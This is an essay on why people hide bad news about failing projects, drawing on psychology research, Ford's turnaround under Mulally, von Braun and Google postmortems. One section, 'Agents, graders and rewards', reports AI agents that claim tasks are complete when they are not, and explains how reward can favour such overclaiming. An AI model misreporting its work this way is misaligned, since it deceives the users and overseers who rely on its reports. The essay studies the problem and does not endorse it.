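# How leaders' responses make it safe to report a project in trouble

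## Why would someone report a failing project as on track?

In a status report, the person running a project regularly gives a superior a short account of how it stands. In large organisations the report usually includes a colour. Green means the project is on plan, yellow (amber in Britain) means it is at risk, and red means it is off plan and nobody has a working fix yet. The colours let an executive with forty projects quickly see which three need attention, but only if the people running those three are willing to mark them red, and often they are not. *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2014), as quoted in Kelly's *Inconvenient Truths of Project Status Reporting*, states that software project managers write biased reports 60 per cent of the time, and that the bias is more than twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic.

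Organisations define the colours in slightly different ways. The IT service of the University of Cambridge bases them on who has to act. Green means the project needs only monitoring. Amber means there is a problem that the delivery team can solve itself, but the group overseeing the team is warned that it may have to step in later. Red means the team cannot solve the problem without that group, so reporting red is in effect a request for help. Even with careful definitions, choosing a colour takes judgement. NISTA, the British government's authority on major projects, asks its reviewers to judge how likely a project is to succeed even when the evidence is inconclusive. This leaves room for a hopeful manager to keep reporting amber as a project gets worse, without clearly lying.

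In an invented example, a water company is replacing its billing software, and the new system has to go live on 1 October. The project manager, Ines, reports to the director of operations every Friday. All spring she correctly marks the project green. In June a trial transfer of customer accounts into the new system loses one account in fifty. Her team thinks it knows why, so she marks the project yellow. In mid-July the fix fails a second trial. The supplier has no other ideas, and the company will miss the October date unless somebody finds another fix. The project is now red, and Ines has to decide by Friday which colour to report.

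### The choice

A project manager who reports that her project is in trouble will probably face immediate consequences, such as hard questions in front of colleagues, a lower opinion of her work, or perhaps the loss of the project. Her fear of these is realistic. The Psychologist describes eleven experiments by Leslie John and colleagues at Harvard in which people thought poorly of those who brought them bad news, even when the messenger plainly had no control over it.

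The director may also help by moving the date, lending an engineer or pressing the supplier. Some organisations have made such help a procedure. From 2021, HM Treasury and the IPA (the Infrastructure and Projects Authority, NISTA's predecessor) jointly led "Response to Red", a scheme that supports large government projects after independent reviewers have rated them red. But Ines cannot count on help, because senior executives often ignore bad news when it reaches them, as the MIT Sloan Management Review article warns.

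If Ines sends yellow again, nothing happens on Friday, and the team has a few more weeks to find a repair. If they find one, nobody ever has to know how bad July was. If they don't, the bills do not go out in October, and the director learns both that the project has failed and that Ines knew. By then the company has spent three more months' money and planned around a date she knew was doubtful. *Bad News Reporting on Troubled IT Projects* (Park, 2007) describes a real case of this kind, the travel reservation system Confirm. Several team members apparently knew of technical and performance problems and chose not to disclose them. Senior management never heard about the problems, and work continued until the project failed.

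A little algebra makes the choice easier to see. Let *C* be the cost to Ines of admitting the trouble now, *H* the value to her of the help she can expect, *p* the probability that the trouble comes out anyway, and *L* the cost to her if it does. Admission is the better course for her when

*C* − *H* < *p* × *L*.

Suppose discovery in October would do her 10 units of harm, she puts the chance of it at one half, and the help is worth 1 unit. Hiding the trouble then does her 5 units of expected harm and loses her the help, so she will admit the trouble if she expects the director's displeasure to do her less than 6 units of harm. With the same failed trial, she will report yellow if she expects 8 units and red if she expects 3.

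This assumes that Ines calculates more coolly than most people would in July with a launch in October. Concealment is probably even more attractive to her than the calculation implies, because October is further off than Friday's meeting and, as Park notes from earlier work on crises, a bad outcome seems less bad the further off it is. The probability *p* is also her own guess, and someone who still half believes in the repair will guess low.

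The director can reduce the penalty for admitting trouble without waiting for anyone, because it consists almost entirely of the director's own reaction. The director can also give much of the help. The other factors are harder to change. The failed trial has already happened, and the harm from an October failure depends in good part on customers and on how far the damage has spread by then. Audits can raise the chance of discovery, but they cost money, and auditors can feel the same pressures. The IPA found that some of its own review teams, who were outsiders to the projects they rated, had let the possible effect of a red rating on the programme influence the colour they gave.

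Ines's choice depends on the reaction she *expects*, because she has to choose her colour before the director reacts. She goes by what happened to the last person who sent red, so a director's private decision to be kind has no effect until people know about it. One Ford executive recalled that people there believed reporting bad news would finish them, and every chart was green (Sellers, 2010, *The “tipping point” in Ford’s turnaround*). Researchers on software projects call this kind of shared expectation a climate. *Reporting bad news about software projects* (Tan, Smith and colleagues, 2003) lists "organizational climate" among the known influences on whether people report bad news, and Park uses "climate of silence" for a common belief that speaking up about problems is useless or dangerous. In that belief, "useless" corresponds to a low *H* and "dangerous" to a high *C*.

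### The mum effect

People hold back bad news even when they have no superior to fear and no part in what went wrong. Psychologists call this the mum effect, after the phrase "keeping mum about undesirable messages". *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) describes a 1970 experiment in which Rosen and Tesser demonstrated it. An experimenter told each of 36 participants that another participant, who was out of the room, should call home for either good or bad news. The experimenters then left, and an actor playing the missing participant walked in. All but one of the 36 mentioned the message. Of those who had heard that the news was good, 82 per cent said so. Of those who had heard that it was bad, 26 per cent did, even after the actor asked whether they knew anything else about the call. In a follow-up two years later, only half the participants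 told the person concerned that the news was bad, whereas 85 per cent told a bystander what kind of news it was. The reluctance seems to come from having to face the person the news will hurt. Tesser and Rosen later listed six possible motives, including guilt, a wish not to spoil the other person's mood, and a fear that the recipient will think less of the messenger.

A superior can remove a subordinate's fear of blame more easily than their dislike of upsetting people, so it matters which motive is stronger. In *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, Dibble (2017) asked students to imagine that they had glimpsed a close friend's exam score and that the friend wanted to know it. On a seven-point scale, average reluctance to share the score was 5.4 when the friend had failed and 2.3 when the friend had passed. Among the 309 students analysed, fear of distressing the friend predicted reluctance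 strongly (a standardised coefficient of 0.79) and fear of blame only weakly (0.12). Fear of blame may matter more for Ines, who is in charge of what failed, than for the students, who weren't responsible for their friend's score. Superiors may therefore be able to do more than these results suggest.

An experiment in Park's dissertation comes closer to Ines's position. It cast 159 students as members of a team on a troubled software project with a serious fault in one of its two modules. Some read that an outside vendor was building the faulty module, and others that they were responsible for it themselves. Those who could blame the vendor were more willing to report the fault. Park, Im and Keil later published this result in *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting* (2008). The students were stating what they would do in an imagined job, so the size of the effect in a real office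 is unknown, but its direction is what one would expect if fear of blame helps keep people from reporting. Park also expects people who cannot pass the blame on to delay reporting while they try to solve the problem themselves, which fairly describes Ines sending another yellow and may not feel like deceit to the person doing it.

Another difference is that Rosen and Tesser's laboratory participants could say nothing, whereas Ines has to choose a colour for her status report. If she gives in to her reluctance to report trouble, her report will be false.

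### Failure, admission and concealment

The director may eventually have three separate things to respond to. The *failure* is that the accounts did not transfer. The *admission* is Ines's report, in July, that her project is in trouble. The *concealment*, if she chooses it, is the yellow or green mark that she sends while knowing better. (A manager who marks a project green by honest mistake has concealed nothing, though from above the two can look identical.)

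Superiors easily confuse these because they learn of the first two together: the director finds out about the failure by reading the admission. Anger about the lost accounts therefore reaches Ines within an hour of her telling the truth, and colleagues who see it will learn that admitting a failure brings anger. The director may sincerely believe that the anger was about the accounts. One way to check is to ask whether Ines would have been treated more leniently if somebody else had found the same fault on the same day. If so, the difference is a penalty for admitting it, whatever the director intended.

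Separating the penalty for failure from the penalty for reporting it changes the calculation. Suppose that 4 of the 8 units Ines fears are for the failure itself, and that she would face them however it came to light. The other 4 are for a public dressing-down for raising it. Suppose also that the 10 she would face in October consist of the same 4 for the failure and 6 for having hidden it. If the director drops the dressing-down, the penalty for admitting the problem falls to 4, or 3 after the help, against an expected 5 for concealing it, so Ines reports the project as red.

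If the chance of discovery is one in five instead of one in two, concealment carries an expected penalty of only 2, and Ines sends yellow even though this director adds no penalty for admission. Even when the penalty for failure is the same whether the failure is admitted or discovered, a reporter is certain to receive it if she admits the failure and may escape it if she conceals it. Where discovery is unlikely, a superior who wants the truth has to do more than avoid punishing the admission. The remaining options are to penalize failure less, penalize concealment more, offer more help, or reward the admission itself. Each has drawbacks, and the obvious worry about penalizing failure less is that people will take less care to avoid it.

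### Agents, graders and rewards

A similar choice about what to report arises when the worker is an AI *agent*, a model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser, and then reports what it did. During training, a *grader*, which can be a person, an automatic test or another AI model, gives each attempt a numerical score called the *reward*. Training then adjusts the model so that behaviour that earned more reward becomes more likely. An agent's final report resembles a status report because its reader has usually not watched the work. One user quoted in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) found only later that one of 15 files "had not actually been updated", though the agent had reported otherwise.

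*MCAIR* (2026) compares whether the record of an agent's steps supports the conclusion that it completed the task with whether its report claims that it did. The report is unfaithful if it claims completion and the record doesn't support that claim. A report that admits a task failed is faithful, as a red mark on Ines's project would be. Gaps between work and report are common. In the tests of *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9 per cent of runs, and for every model most of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report. The grader has the superior's role here, and the parallel holds even if the agent isn't afraid of anything. If reports of success earn more reward than admissions of failure, training makes reports of success more frequent.

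## What happened when an executive first showed red at Ford, and did the openness last?

Alan Mulally came to Ford from the aircraft maker Boeing in September 2006, when Bill Ford, the founder's great-grandson, stepped down as chief executive. Ford (2007) reported a net loss of $12.7 billion for that year, after a profit of $1.4 billion the year before. Mulally has since spoken of a loss of $17 billion. He may be referring to the car business alone, for which Ford's *2006 Annual Report* (2007) shows a pre-tax loss of $17.0 billion. The lending business's profits and the effect of taxes reduce that to a net loss of $12.6 billion, slightly less than the company first announced.

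### The Thursday meeting

Mulally ran the company through the Business Plan Review, a meeting that was part of a management system he had developed at Boeing. The head of every business and function had to attend every Thursday morning, in person or by remote link. Chief Executive's *Alan Mulally On The Power Of Transparency* gives the meeting's length as 90 minutes, although Mulally called it a half-day session in the annual report. Some executives asked to stay away because their divisions needed them. According to *How CEO's drive saved car giant Ford from the scrapyard* (2024), an article from the Swiss business school IMD, Mulally told them with a smile that this didn't make them bad people, but that they couldn't be part of the Ford team.

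Mulally also made the executives present their own figures, which some had been leaving to their divisional finance chiefs. Ford people at the time kept different numbers for different audiences. According to IMD, they inflated demand forecasts to get lower prices from suppliers, gave Wall Street cautious forecasts that the company could later beat, and exaggerated the revenue from proposed models so that the finance staff would approve them. This is harder in front of all one's colleagues, since one of them may know the figures are wrong. For someone facing Ines's choice, the meeting probably raised the chance of discovery even before anyone had been applauded for showing red.

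Each item on the charts carried a colour. Chief Executive and USA Today (2014) credit Mulally with introducing the colour code, whereas Sellers describes it as standard practice at Ford and says the charts at most of its meetings had been green in those days. The charts stayed green after Mulally arrived. He told USA Today that this went on week after week and that he did not believe it: "Guys, we're losing billions."

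Fear of reporting bad news probably explains most of the green on the charts. Ford was cutting its production by 21 per cent through December, according to *Ford Struggles With Massive Upheaval in 2006* (Pope, 2007), and it is hard to believe that everything there was on plan. Some of the green could still have been honest, because a plan can include a loss. Most of the $12.7 billion loss came from special items, chiefly restructuring costs and write-downs of fixed assets, and without them the company's after-tax loss was $2.8 billion. An executive who was closing a factory on schedule could honestly have marked the closure green while it added to the loss.

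### The red mark on the Edge

Mark Fields ran Ford's business in North and South America. One of his most important projects was the Edge, a crossover (a sport utility vehicle built like a car). Ford had committed $820 million to the site in Oakville, Ontario, that would build the Edge and a sister model. USA Today reports that something went wrong with the tailgate shortly before the launch. IMD describes a safety issue that would delay shipments to dealers. Chief Executive describes a serious production problem in Canada, which fits the Oakville plant. All three could be describing the same fault.

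Fields decided to delay the launch, and at the next review he showed it in red. Nobody spoke. "All the chairs moved away from me," he recalled in Sellers's published account. According to IMD, his colleagues thought he was finished.

Then Mulally started to clap. He thanked Fields for the transparency and asked what the others could do to help. The head of quality promised to send his experts right away, and the head of purchasing volunteered to contact the suppliers. A few months later, the annual report listed Bennie Fowler as head of quality and Tony Brown as head of purchasing.

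Mulally told International Business Times that he spoke less than anyone at the weekly reviews and asked few detailed questions. He relied on seeing the same people a week later, when none of them would want to tell the team they had been too busy to work on their red item. Under this routine, Fields, who had kept his job, had to report on the Edge again the next Thursday and show what he had done about the problem.

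Fields may have had less to lose than the others at the table by displeasing Mulally, because his job already seemed insecure. IMD describes him as unsure whether he would stay at Ford, and Shen (2017), in *3 Things to Know About Ousted Ford CEO Mark Fields*, reports that people had not expected him to keep his job once Mulally arrived. He had led Way Forward, the North American restructuring plan of January 2006, which many analysts dismissed as a rehash of an earlier plan.

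The fault was also hard to hide, because dealers were waiting for the cars and would sooner or later have asked where they were. Fields could either tell Mulally on Thursday or let him find out soon afterwards. Showing red in that room still took nerve, but it is weak evidence of how safe the meeting had become. Samilton, in *Hear Mark Fields describe the day Ford's dysfunctional culture began to crumble*, calls him the first to test whether the new boss meant what he said, which seems about right. Colleagues with slower, less visible troubles and careers they wanted to keep faced a harder decision, and what they did in the following weeks is better evidence.

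### How soon did the others follow?

The accounts disagree on this. MIT Sloan's *Retired Ford chief Alan Mulally on automaker’s dark days and new future* describes Mulally telling the story to students. He told it again years after leaving Ford, at the gathering that Chief Executive reported.

| Account | What was wrong | How the help came | When others showed red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields, in Sellers | A problem with the Edge launch | Not mentioned | No date given, but he calls the meeting a "tipping point" |
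| Mulally, in MIT Sloan | Not specified | One colleague offered and another joined in | The next week the charts "began to look like a rainbow" |
| Mulally, in Chief Executive | A production problem in Canada | Mulally asked what everyone could do | More red the next week, and the whole team "within weeks" |
| Retelling by IMD | A safety issue that delayed shipping | Mulally asked who could help, and two executives volunteered | Red and yellow "all over" a week later |

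In both of Mulally's versions and in IMD's, at least some colleagues showed trouble the following Thursday. What the episode can teach depends on whether most of them did so then or only after several more weeks. After one week, the others had seen a single round of applause and a colleague who still had his job. After four or five weeks, they would have seen several people show red and come to no harm. If the whole group changed at once, one good reaction was enough to overcome years of experience. If the change was slow, the later reactions also mattered a good deal, and a superior who handled the first admission well and the second badly might have failed to change the group's behavior.

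The versions also differ on whether Mulally had to ask the colleagues to help. In the MIT talk, they offer help unasked. In the Chief Executive and IMD versions, Mulally asks for it, and USA Today writes that the suggestions came "at Mulally's prodding". The prompted version is more believable because the colleagues had just moved their chairs away.

All of this comes from witnesses with a stake in the story. Fields told his version while Mulally was his boss, and Mulally has told his as the creator of a management method. Hoffman's *American Icon* (2012) comes closest to an outside investigation. Hoffman, a journalist at the Detroit News, had access to internal documents and to Mulally, Bill Ford and other executives, but he too relied on the people in the room for what happened there. In a sentence that Fortune (2012) quotes from the book, he attributes the turnaround to executives no longer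 basing decisions on what was good for their own careers. The IMD article makes the same point in nearly the same words and recommends the book, so its agreement adds little support.

Amy Edmondson and Olivia Jung wrote a teaching case on the turnaround, which Harvard Business School published in 2021, about fifteen years after the meeting. Their abstract, reproduced by Bookshare, puts the loss Ford anticipated in 2006 at $17 billion, the same figure as in Mulally's later accounts. In it they blame an "ego-driven corporate culture", among other things, and give a prominent place to Mulally's "charismatic leadership", a different emphasis from Hoffman's. The difference matters because another company can try to change its executives' incentives to tell the truth but can't easily acquire Mulally's charm.

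The only document from the time is Mulally's letter in the annual report, dated March 2007. He wrote that the team discussed problems candidly at its weekly meeting and that all its members helped look for solutions. So the practice of helping, or at least the wish to be known for it, dates from his first six months. The letter does not mention Fields or the red chart, and Mulally was writing to shareholders he needed to reassure. None of these accounts gives a weekly count of red items, which would show how fast the change came.

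### Applause, help and the other ingredients

Mulally applauded when Fields showed the red chart, and he did not reprimand him then or later. He also got Fields practical help and expected to hear about progress the next week. Each of these responses could have changed, in a different way, how the people watching judged the risk of reporting trouble.

Everyone saw the applause immediately, but it didn't prove that reporting red was safe. A superior can applaud someone one day and dismiss them the next, so executives who had spent their careers at Ford had reason to wait and see. Only as the weeks passed and Fields stayed could they see that he wasn't being punished. The help would have appealed even to someone who cared nothing for Mulally's approval and just wanted the tailgate fixed. Mulally treated help as central in a McKinsey interview, *Leading in the 21st century* (2013). If an employee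 stopped production on a vehicle, he said, someone at the old Ford would have "jumped all over them", and it was more productive to ask what one could do to help. The weekly follow-up made a red mark a commitment to work on the problem, so nobody could use red as an excuse and then forget about it.

Because all four happened together, we can't tell from this episode which of them led the other executives to show red. That would require comparing executives who got applause but no engineers with executives who got engineers but no applause, and Ford did not make that comparison.

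Other conditions had changed as well. Mulally was an outsider who had approved none of the troubled projects, so bad news about them did not reflect on him. He was also tougher than the story of the clapping suggests. *How Alan Mulally rescued Ford* (2012), the Los Angeles Times review of Hoffman's book, calls him one of "business' toughest, most ruthless managers". Fortune's review reports that he eliminated the job of one executive who would not follow his direction and pushed another into early retirement for working badly with colleagues. He told McKinsey that those who preferred to work differently would either adopt the Ford culture or leave. The people at the Thursday meeting therefore had two reasons to start showing red. Mulally welcomed it, and those who resisted his way of working did not last. The second reason may have contributed as much to their sudden openness as the first.

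The rainbow of charts also doesn't prove that managers were being honest, because once the chief executive has applauded a red mark, showing one becomes a way to please him. A manager might mark a project red when it is only a little late. More red is consistent with greater honesty, but confirming this would require checking the colours against how the projects turned out, which the accounts of the meeting don't do.

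### Did the openness save Ford?

Fields called the meeting a tipping point for the company, and IMD calls it the defining moment of the turnaround. Ford did recover. When McKinsey interviewed Mulally in 2013, the company had made a profit every year since 2009, including $6.6 billion in 2010. It was also the only one of Detroit's three big carmakers to get through the 2008–2009 crisis without a government bailout.

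A simpler explanation for much of this is that Ford borrowed heavily before Lehman Brothers collapsed and credit dried up. Late in 2006, less than two years before the collapse, it completed $23.5 billion of new funding, which brought the cash and credit available to its car business to $46 billion. Mulally deserves some recognition for the loans, but the Los Angeles Times review notes that the borrowing was under way before he arrived. *Mulally's Ford legacy* (Taylor and Ziegler, 2014) adds that he was also lucky that car sales revived with the economy while he was still in charge.

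The cuts also began before Mulally. Under the Way Forward plan, Ford was to close 14 plants and shed 25,000 to 30,000 hourly jobs by 2012. Shortly after he arrived, the company moved the date for the job cuts up to 2008, added 10,000 more salaried positions to the cuts, and set out to reduce annual operating costs by another $5 billion. Some 38,000 union members accepted buyouts. The Edge was also part of the Way Forward plan.

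Mulally then sold Aston Martin, Jaguar, Land Rover and Volvo to focus the company on the Ford brand. He considers this focus one of the main reasons for the recovery. Taylor and Ziegler think selling Jaguar and Land Rover was a mistake. The Indian company Tata paid $2.3 billion for the pair and, after investing in new models, earned back the price several times over.

IMD argues that any third-rate consultant could have drawn up this list of measures, and that the hard part was getting a divided company to carry it out. That argument favours the Thursday meeting, and Ford's history gives it some support. Analysts had complained that Way Forward repeated a plan from 2002 and, by the middle of 2006, that it moved too slowly. If similar cuts had failed to rescue Ford before and then succeeded under Mulally, something else must have changed, and frank weekly reports to the people who could fix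 things are a good candidate. But the deadlines and the supply of cash had changed in the same few months. The meeting probably helped Ford carry out its plan, but nobody can work out from one company's recovery how much it helped compared with the $23.5 billion.

### The meeting after Mulally

Fields, who had shown the first red, took over the Thursday meeting and began receiving the reports himself in late 2012, when Ford made him chief operating officer (Taylor, 2012, *Ford CEO Alan Mulally plans for his future succession*). He became chief executive in July 2014. Taylor and Ziegler doubted at the time that he could maintain the harmony Mulally had established, because some people found him slick and insincere and because his closeness to Bill Ford might revive the company's palace politics.

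Most press coverage of the top team under Fields dates from May 2017, when the board dismissed him, and it is unflattering. Jalopnik's *Ford CEO Mark Fields Fired In Management Shakeup* quotes an insider who had told Forbes that without Mulally it was "back to the inmates running the asylum". Critics cited by Gardner Business Media said Fields had let infighting and turf battles return, and an unnamed source in South China Morning Post's *Ford fires CEO Mark Fields for failing to boost profits* said the company was drifting on quality and morale. The most pertinent report is The Truth About Cars' *Ex-Ford CEO Fields Tried to Oust Top Executive Before Being Fired* (2017), which relays a claim by Automotive News's sources about Joe Hinrichs, who then held Fields's old job as head of the Americas. They said that Fields, shortly before his own dismissal, asked the board for permission to dismiss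 Hinrichs to relieve scrutiny of his own performance. If that is true, an executive at the Thursday meeting in 2017 had good reason to fear that Fields would shift blame onto subordinates.

These reports deserve some suspicion because their sources are mostly anonymous and spoke when the board needed to justify a surprising decision. Fields had produced record profits, and *After Fields, is anyone safe?* (Automotive News Europe, 2017) describes industry executives as baffled by his dismissal, though Ford's share price had fallen by well over a third. According to Fortune (2017), Bill Ford said he worried that the company had split between people working on today's cars and people working on tomorrow's, and that one group would feel left out. Such rivalry can make people less willing to admit trouble in front of each other, but it isn't the same as hiding trouble. None of these reports describes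 the charts returning to green.

Rendell (2017) reported in *Ford's master plan to rebuild its business* that Fields's successor, Jim Hackett, was shifting the Business Plan Review from weekly problem solving to future products and strategy, and that a secondary group would handle daily operations. By June 2017, the routine in which an executive showed the whole top team a red item and reported back a week later had lasted more than ten years, a long time for a practice that depended so heavily on one person.

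### Below the top team

A better test of the openness is how far down the company it reached. Mulally applauded an executive near the top of a company with more than 280,000 employees, most of whom would never attend a Business Plan Review. The most troubling evidence about whether it reached them concerns an automatic transmission, the DPS6 or PowerShift, that Ford put into Fiestas from the 2011 model year and Focuses from the 2012 model year, midway through Mulally's time as chief executive.

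The DPS6 transmission had two clutches that worked without oil. This made it lighter and cheaper than a conventional automatic and could save fuel, but many shuddered, slipped or made the car accelerate unevenly. By 2019 Ford faced many lawsuits. Michigan Public (2019) reported that Australia had fined the company $10 million and that Thai courts had awarded damages to owners. Deadline Detroit cites an estimated cost to Ford of $3 billion.

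The Detroit Free Press investigated the transmission in the summer of 2019 and interviewed seven Ford insiders for a December follow-up, which The Truth About Cars (2019) quotes. One engineer said that the design "was someone's baby" and that people were afraid to say no when a manager came up with an idea. Later, when Ford had spent so much that any fix would be very expensive, engineers did speak up. "We'd raise our hands and be told, 'Don't be naysayers,'" one of them recalled. Anyone who kept asking questions was accused of mutiny, so people stopped objecting and tried to make the transmission work.

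The first of these recollections describes silence, and the second describes people who gave the warning and got the kind of response that teaches others not to. An engineer reports to a manager, who reports to another manager, and the engineer cares about the reaction of the manager he will see tomorrow. Mulally's applause could influence him only if each layer of managers in between responded the same way, and those managers had their own budgets and launch dates to protect.

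It is unclear whether the warnings reached the Thursday meeting. Middle managers may have stopped them, in which case the openness at the top failed to spread. Or the top team may have known and gone ahead because Ford was unwilling to scrap the project during a recession. The Truth About Cars mentions that company lawyers had serious doubts about the technology during development, which suggests that the engineers were not the only ones who knew of the trouble. In Ethical Systems' *The Psychology of Ford’s Fiesta and Focus Cover-Up*, the researcher Caterina Bulgarella says that the money already spent makes it harder for people to acknowledge how bad a problem is. On that view, even an honest red chart might have changed nothing, because the people reading it did not want to act on it.

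Ford disputes this account. It says the cars were safe when introduced and still are, and it extended warranties on the transmission. Seven people are also a small sample. Most spoke anonymously and years later, and some told the newspaper they hoped talking would ease their guilt. Mulally told International Business Times that during his eight years employee engagement rose from about 25 to over 90 per cent, and satisfaction from about 40 to over 90 per cent. These figures make it unlikely that most of Ford's staff worked in fear, but an engineer who likes the job can still keep quiet about a problem with the transmission.

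The transmission may even show a weakness in Mulally's method. His letter of March 2007 lists a "find-a-way" attitude among the key elements of every meeting, and he told McKinsey that there is always a way forward. That is more encouraging for an executive with a faulty tailgate than for an engineer who believes that the design cannot work, because the engineer is reporting that there is no way forward. The Truth About Cars writes that those who spoke up about the DPS6 were encouraged to find fixes, and a manager who gave that answer might sincerely have thought he was following the chief executive's example.

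Ford could respond quickly to bad news when a fix was within reach. Ford's *Customer Satisfaction and Quality* describes a recall of about 20,000 Fusion cars from the 2013 model year whose headlamps could grow dim. Ford found the cause and had a fix less than two months after the first reports, which it credits to its efforts to build a culture of solving problems without pointing fingers. A problem like that would probably not have stayed red for long. The engineers working on the DPS6, by contrast, were reporting a problem they could not fix, on a project too expensive to abandon, and their managers told them to stop being naysayers.

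## Who else has rewarded people for admitting trouble, and what followed?

The accounts of Ford's turnaround don't include a count of red charts, but Denmark's air traffic service counted its reports when parliament decided in 2001 to protect controllers who reported their own mistakes. In two stories more like Ford's, a rocket engineer received champagne for admitting trouble in the 1950s and a software engineer at Google received applause in 2014, but neither story includes a count.

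### Champagne for an engineer

Wernher von Braun, the engineer who directed missile development for the US Army in Huntsville, Alabama, told the champagne story himself in the first issue of the trade magazine Missiles and Rockets (1956). One of his team's early Redstone missiles had developed trouble in mid-flight. Its radio signals were normal up to that instant, so the engineers could tell roughly where the fault was. But they had tested that part carefully in the laboratory, and every explanation sounded far-fetched. They settled on the most likely one and began working on a fix.

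Then a member of the firing group came to von Braun's office and told him that, while tightening a connection during launch preparations, he had touched a contact with his screwdriver and drawn a spark. The system checked out well afterwards, so he thought no more about it until everybody began to suspect that apparatus. A quick study indicated that the spark had caused the problem. Von Braun called off the remedy and sent the engineer a bottle of champagne because he wanted everybody to know "that honesty pays off".

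The engineer's admission was worth far more than the bottle, because without it von Braun's shops would have altered a part that had nothing wrong with it, and another launch crew might have caused the same spark. A test missile flies only once, with no pilot to describe what went wrong, and its wreckage may be at the bottom of the ocean. Von Braun reckoned that a new missile system used up 50 to 100 missiles in development alone, and his shops had to work every design change into missiles already half built.

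It was also a harder admission than the one at Ford. Dealers would have noticed if the Edge had not arrived, but nobody else seems to have known about the spark, and the team already had an explanation it was willing to accept. In Ines's calculation, the chance of discovery, *p*, was close to zero. Neither fear of being found out nor the champagne, which came afterwards, can therefore explain why the engineer spoke up. He may have cared about the missile, or he may have expected a mild reaction. Ward writes in *Wernher von Braun* that people considered von Braun too compassionate to reprimand his staff, and that he usually left this to his deputy, Eberhard Rees.

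The bottle could only affect people who heard about it, and von Braun does not say whether any of them later admitted mistakes of their own. A discouraging recollection from the following decade comes from *Alex McCool* (1998), an oral history interview with an engineer who had joined the Huntsville team in 1954. North American, a contractor, was building the 33-foot-wide second stage of the Saturn moon rocket, and its workers kept dropping things into a narrow joint beside the tank. McCool and his colleagues made the company X-ray the whole joint. The X-rays showed pens, combs, pliers and scissors, and the company displayed them in the factory for the workers to see. McCool does not say whether anyone had reported a lost tool, but if workers had regularly done so, the X-rays would hardly have been necessary. Because they worked for a contractor, what happened to a man who reported dropping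 his pliers depended on his foreman, not on von Braun.

Von Braun published the champagne story within a few years of the launch, but he was the superior in it, he was explaining his own principles of management, and he did not name the engineer. McCool, who seems to have checked the story with another colleague, remembered the bottle as scotch and said von Braun stayed to help drink it. In his version, the engineer had failed to connect a wire. That changes the lesson, because it is easier to forgive someone for taking too much care than for forgetting a wire. Ward's version, from about fifty years after the event, follows the 1956 article so closely that it adds no independent support.

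Von Braun was less open with the people above him, although in his article he had called absolute honesty indispensable to a team. According to Ward, in the 1960s he had a large water tank built for testing space equipment, using his own welders and money borrowed from various accounts. Congress would have restricted its use, so he called it "equipment" instead of a "facility" and did not ask. Congress eventually found out and imposed the restrictions, but by then he had his tank. He had advised his inner circle to build first and "take the slap on the wrist". He made the same kind of calculation as Ines, concealing the tank because he might have lost it by asking openly and would face only a mild penalty if discovered.

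### Applause and postmortems at Google

*Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in Google's book on keeping large systems reliable, describes how the company's engineers routinely write a postmortem after a serious incident in one of its computer systems. The postmortem records what broke, what harm it did, how people responded, why it happened and what they will do to prevent it from happening again. Teams agree in advance which incidents need one. Common criteria are any data loss, an interruption to users beyond a set threshold, a repair that takes too long, and a failure that the monitoring missed. Anyone with a stake in an incident can also request a postmortem. The writers must assume that everyone involved meant well and did the right thing with the information they had. Senior engineers then review the draft, and the team shares it as widely as it can.

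Criteria like these would have made July easier for Ines. If she and the director had agreed in the spring that a second failed trial makes the project red, she would not have had to choose a colour, and her colleagues would have had less reason to see the red mark as a confession. Somebody would still have to report the failed trial, and might be tempted to call it a partial success. Google leaves its teams some flexibility too. But it is harder to misreport a trial result than to choose a colour that is too optimistic.

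At one of Google's weekly all-hands meetings in 2014, on a day devoted to postmortems, an engineer described a software release he had pushed out. He had tested it thoroughly, but an unexpected interaction took down a critical service for four minutes, until he reversed the change. The audience of thousands, including founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, gave him a huge round of applause. He also received two peer bonuses, which are token cash awards that Google employees give one another.

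The engineer admitted very little that his colleagues did not already know or could not easily find out, because a critical service had stopped working just after he changed it. This makes the episode less like a larger version of the Thursday meeting at Ford than it appears. By Google's own account, the bonuses recognised his "quick and level-headed handling of the incident". If he had spent four hours looking in the wrong place, his colleagues could have learned more from an honest account of those hours, but an engineer in that position could not tell from the applause in 2014 how they would receive it.

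The less theatrical parts of the routine may do more for that engineer. Google shares a well-written postmortem with the whole company in a monthly newsletter, reading clubs discuss old ones, and new engineers act out past outages with one of them in charge. Google also recommends that managers count good postmortems in people's favour when assessing performance, and warns against stigmatising a person or team that writes many of them. The warning is sensible, because a manager who sees one team with twelve postmortems and another with two will easily conclude that the first is worse at its job.

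Google states confidently that it has fewer outages because of this culture. It gives no figures and does not say when the practice began, so outsiders cannot compare outages before and after. Even with figures, the claim would be hard to check, because continual software improvements should reduce outages anyway. The more relevant number would be the share of incidents that met the criteria for a postmortem but never got one.

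The routine at least seems to have lasted, since Google's page for a rewritten edition of *Site Reliability Engineering* still offers the chapter about a decade later. A companion chapter with the same title, *Postmortem Culture*, explains how to recognise and remedy early signs that the culture is breaking down, so Google has probably had to deal with some.

### Denmark protects its controllers

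Air traffic controllers have to keep aircraft at least a set distance apart. When two aircraft come closer than that, they call it a loss of separation. Usually the aircraft pass each other safely and no passenger hears about it, so a controller who has made a mistake can be tempted to say nothing.

In 2000 many people in Danish aviation believed that air traffic controllers were not reporting incidents because they feared sanctions, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*. It draws on an article by Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, who headed incident investigation at Naviair, the Danish air traffic service. The chairman of the controllers' association explained the obstacles to reporting in a prime-time television interview, and a parliamentary committee then asked the association to make its case. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004) describes the interview and the committee's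 request. It was published by GAIN, an international network of airlines, authorities and unions that shared safety information.

A new clause in the Danish bill, published in the parliamentary record Folketingstidende, barred courts from punishing people for breaches of the aviation rules that they had properly reported and that had not led to an aircraft accident or incident. The law came into force in August 2001. SKYbrary explains that it also bars employers from disciplining an air traffic controller on the basis of a report submitted within 72 hours. Investigators must keep the reporter's name confidential, and revealing it is an offence. The protection does not cover sabotage, gross negligence or mistakes due to drink or drugs.

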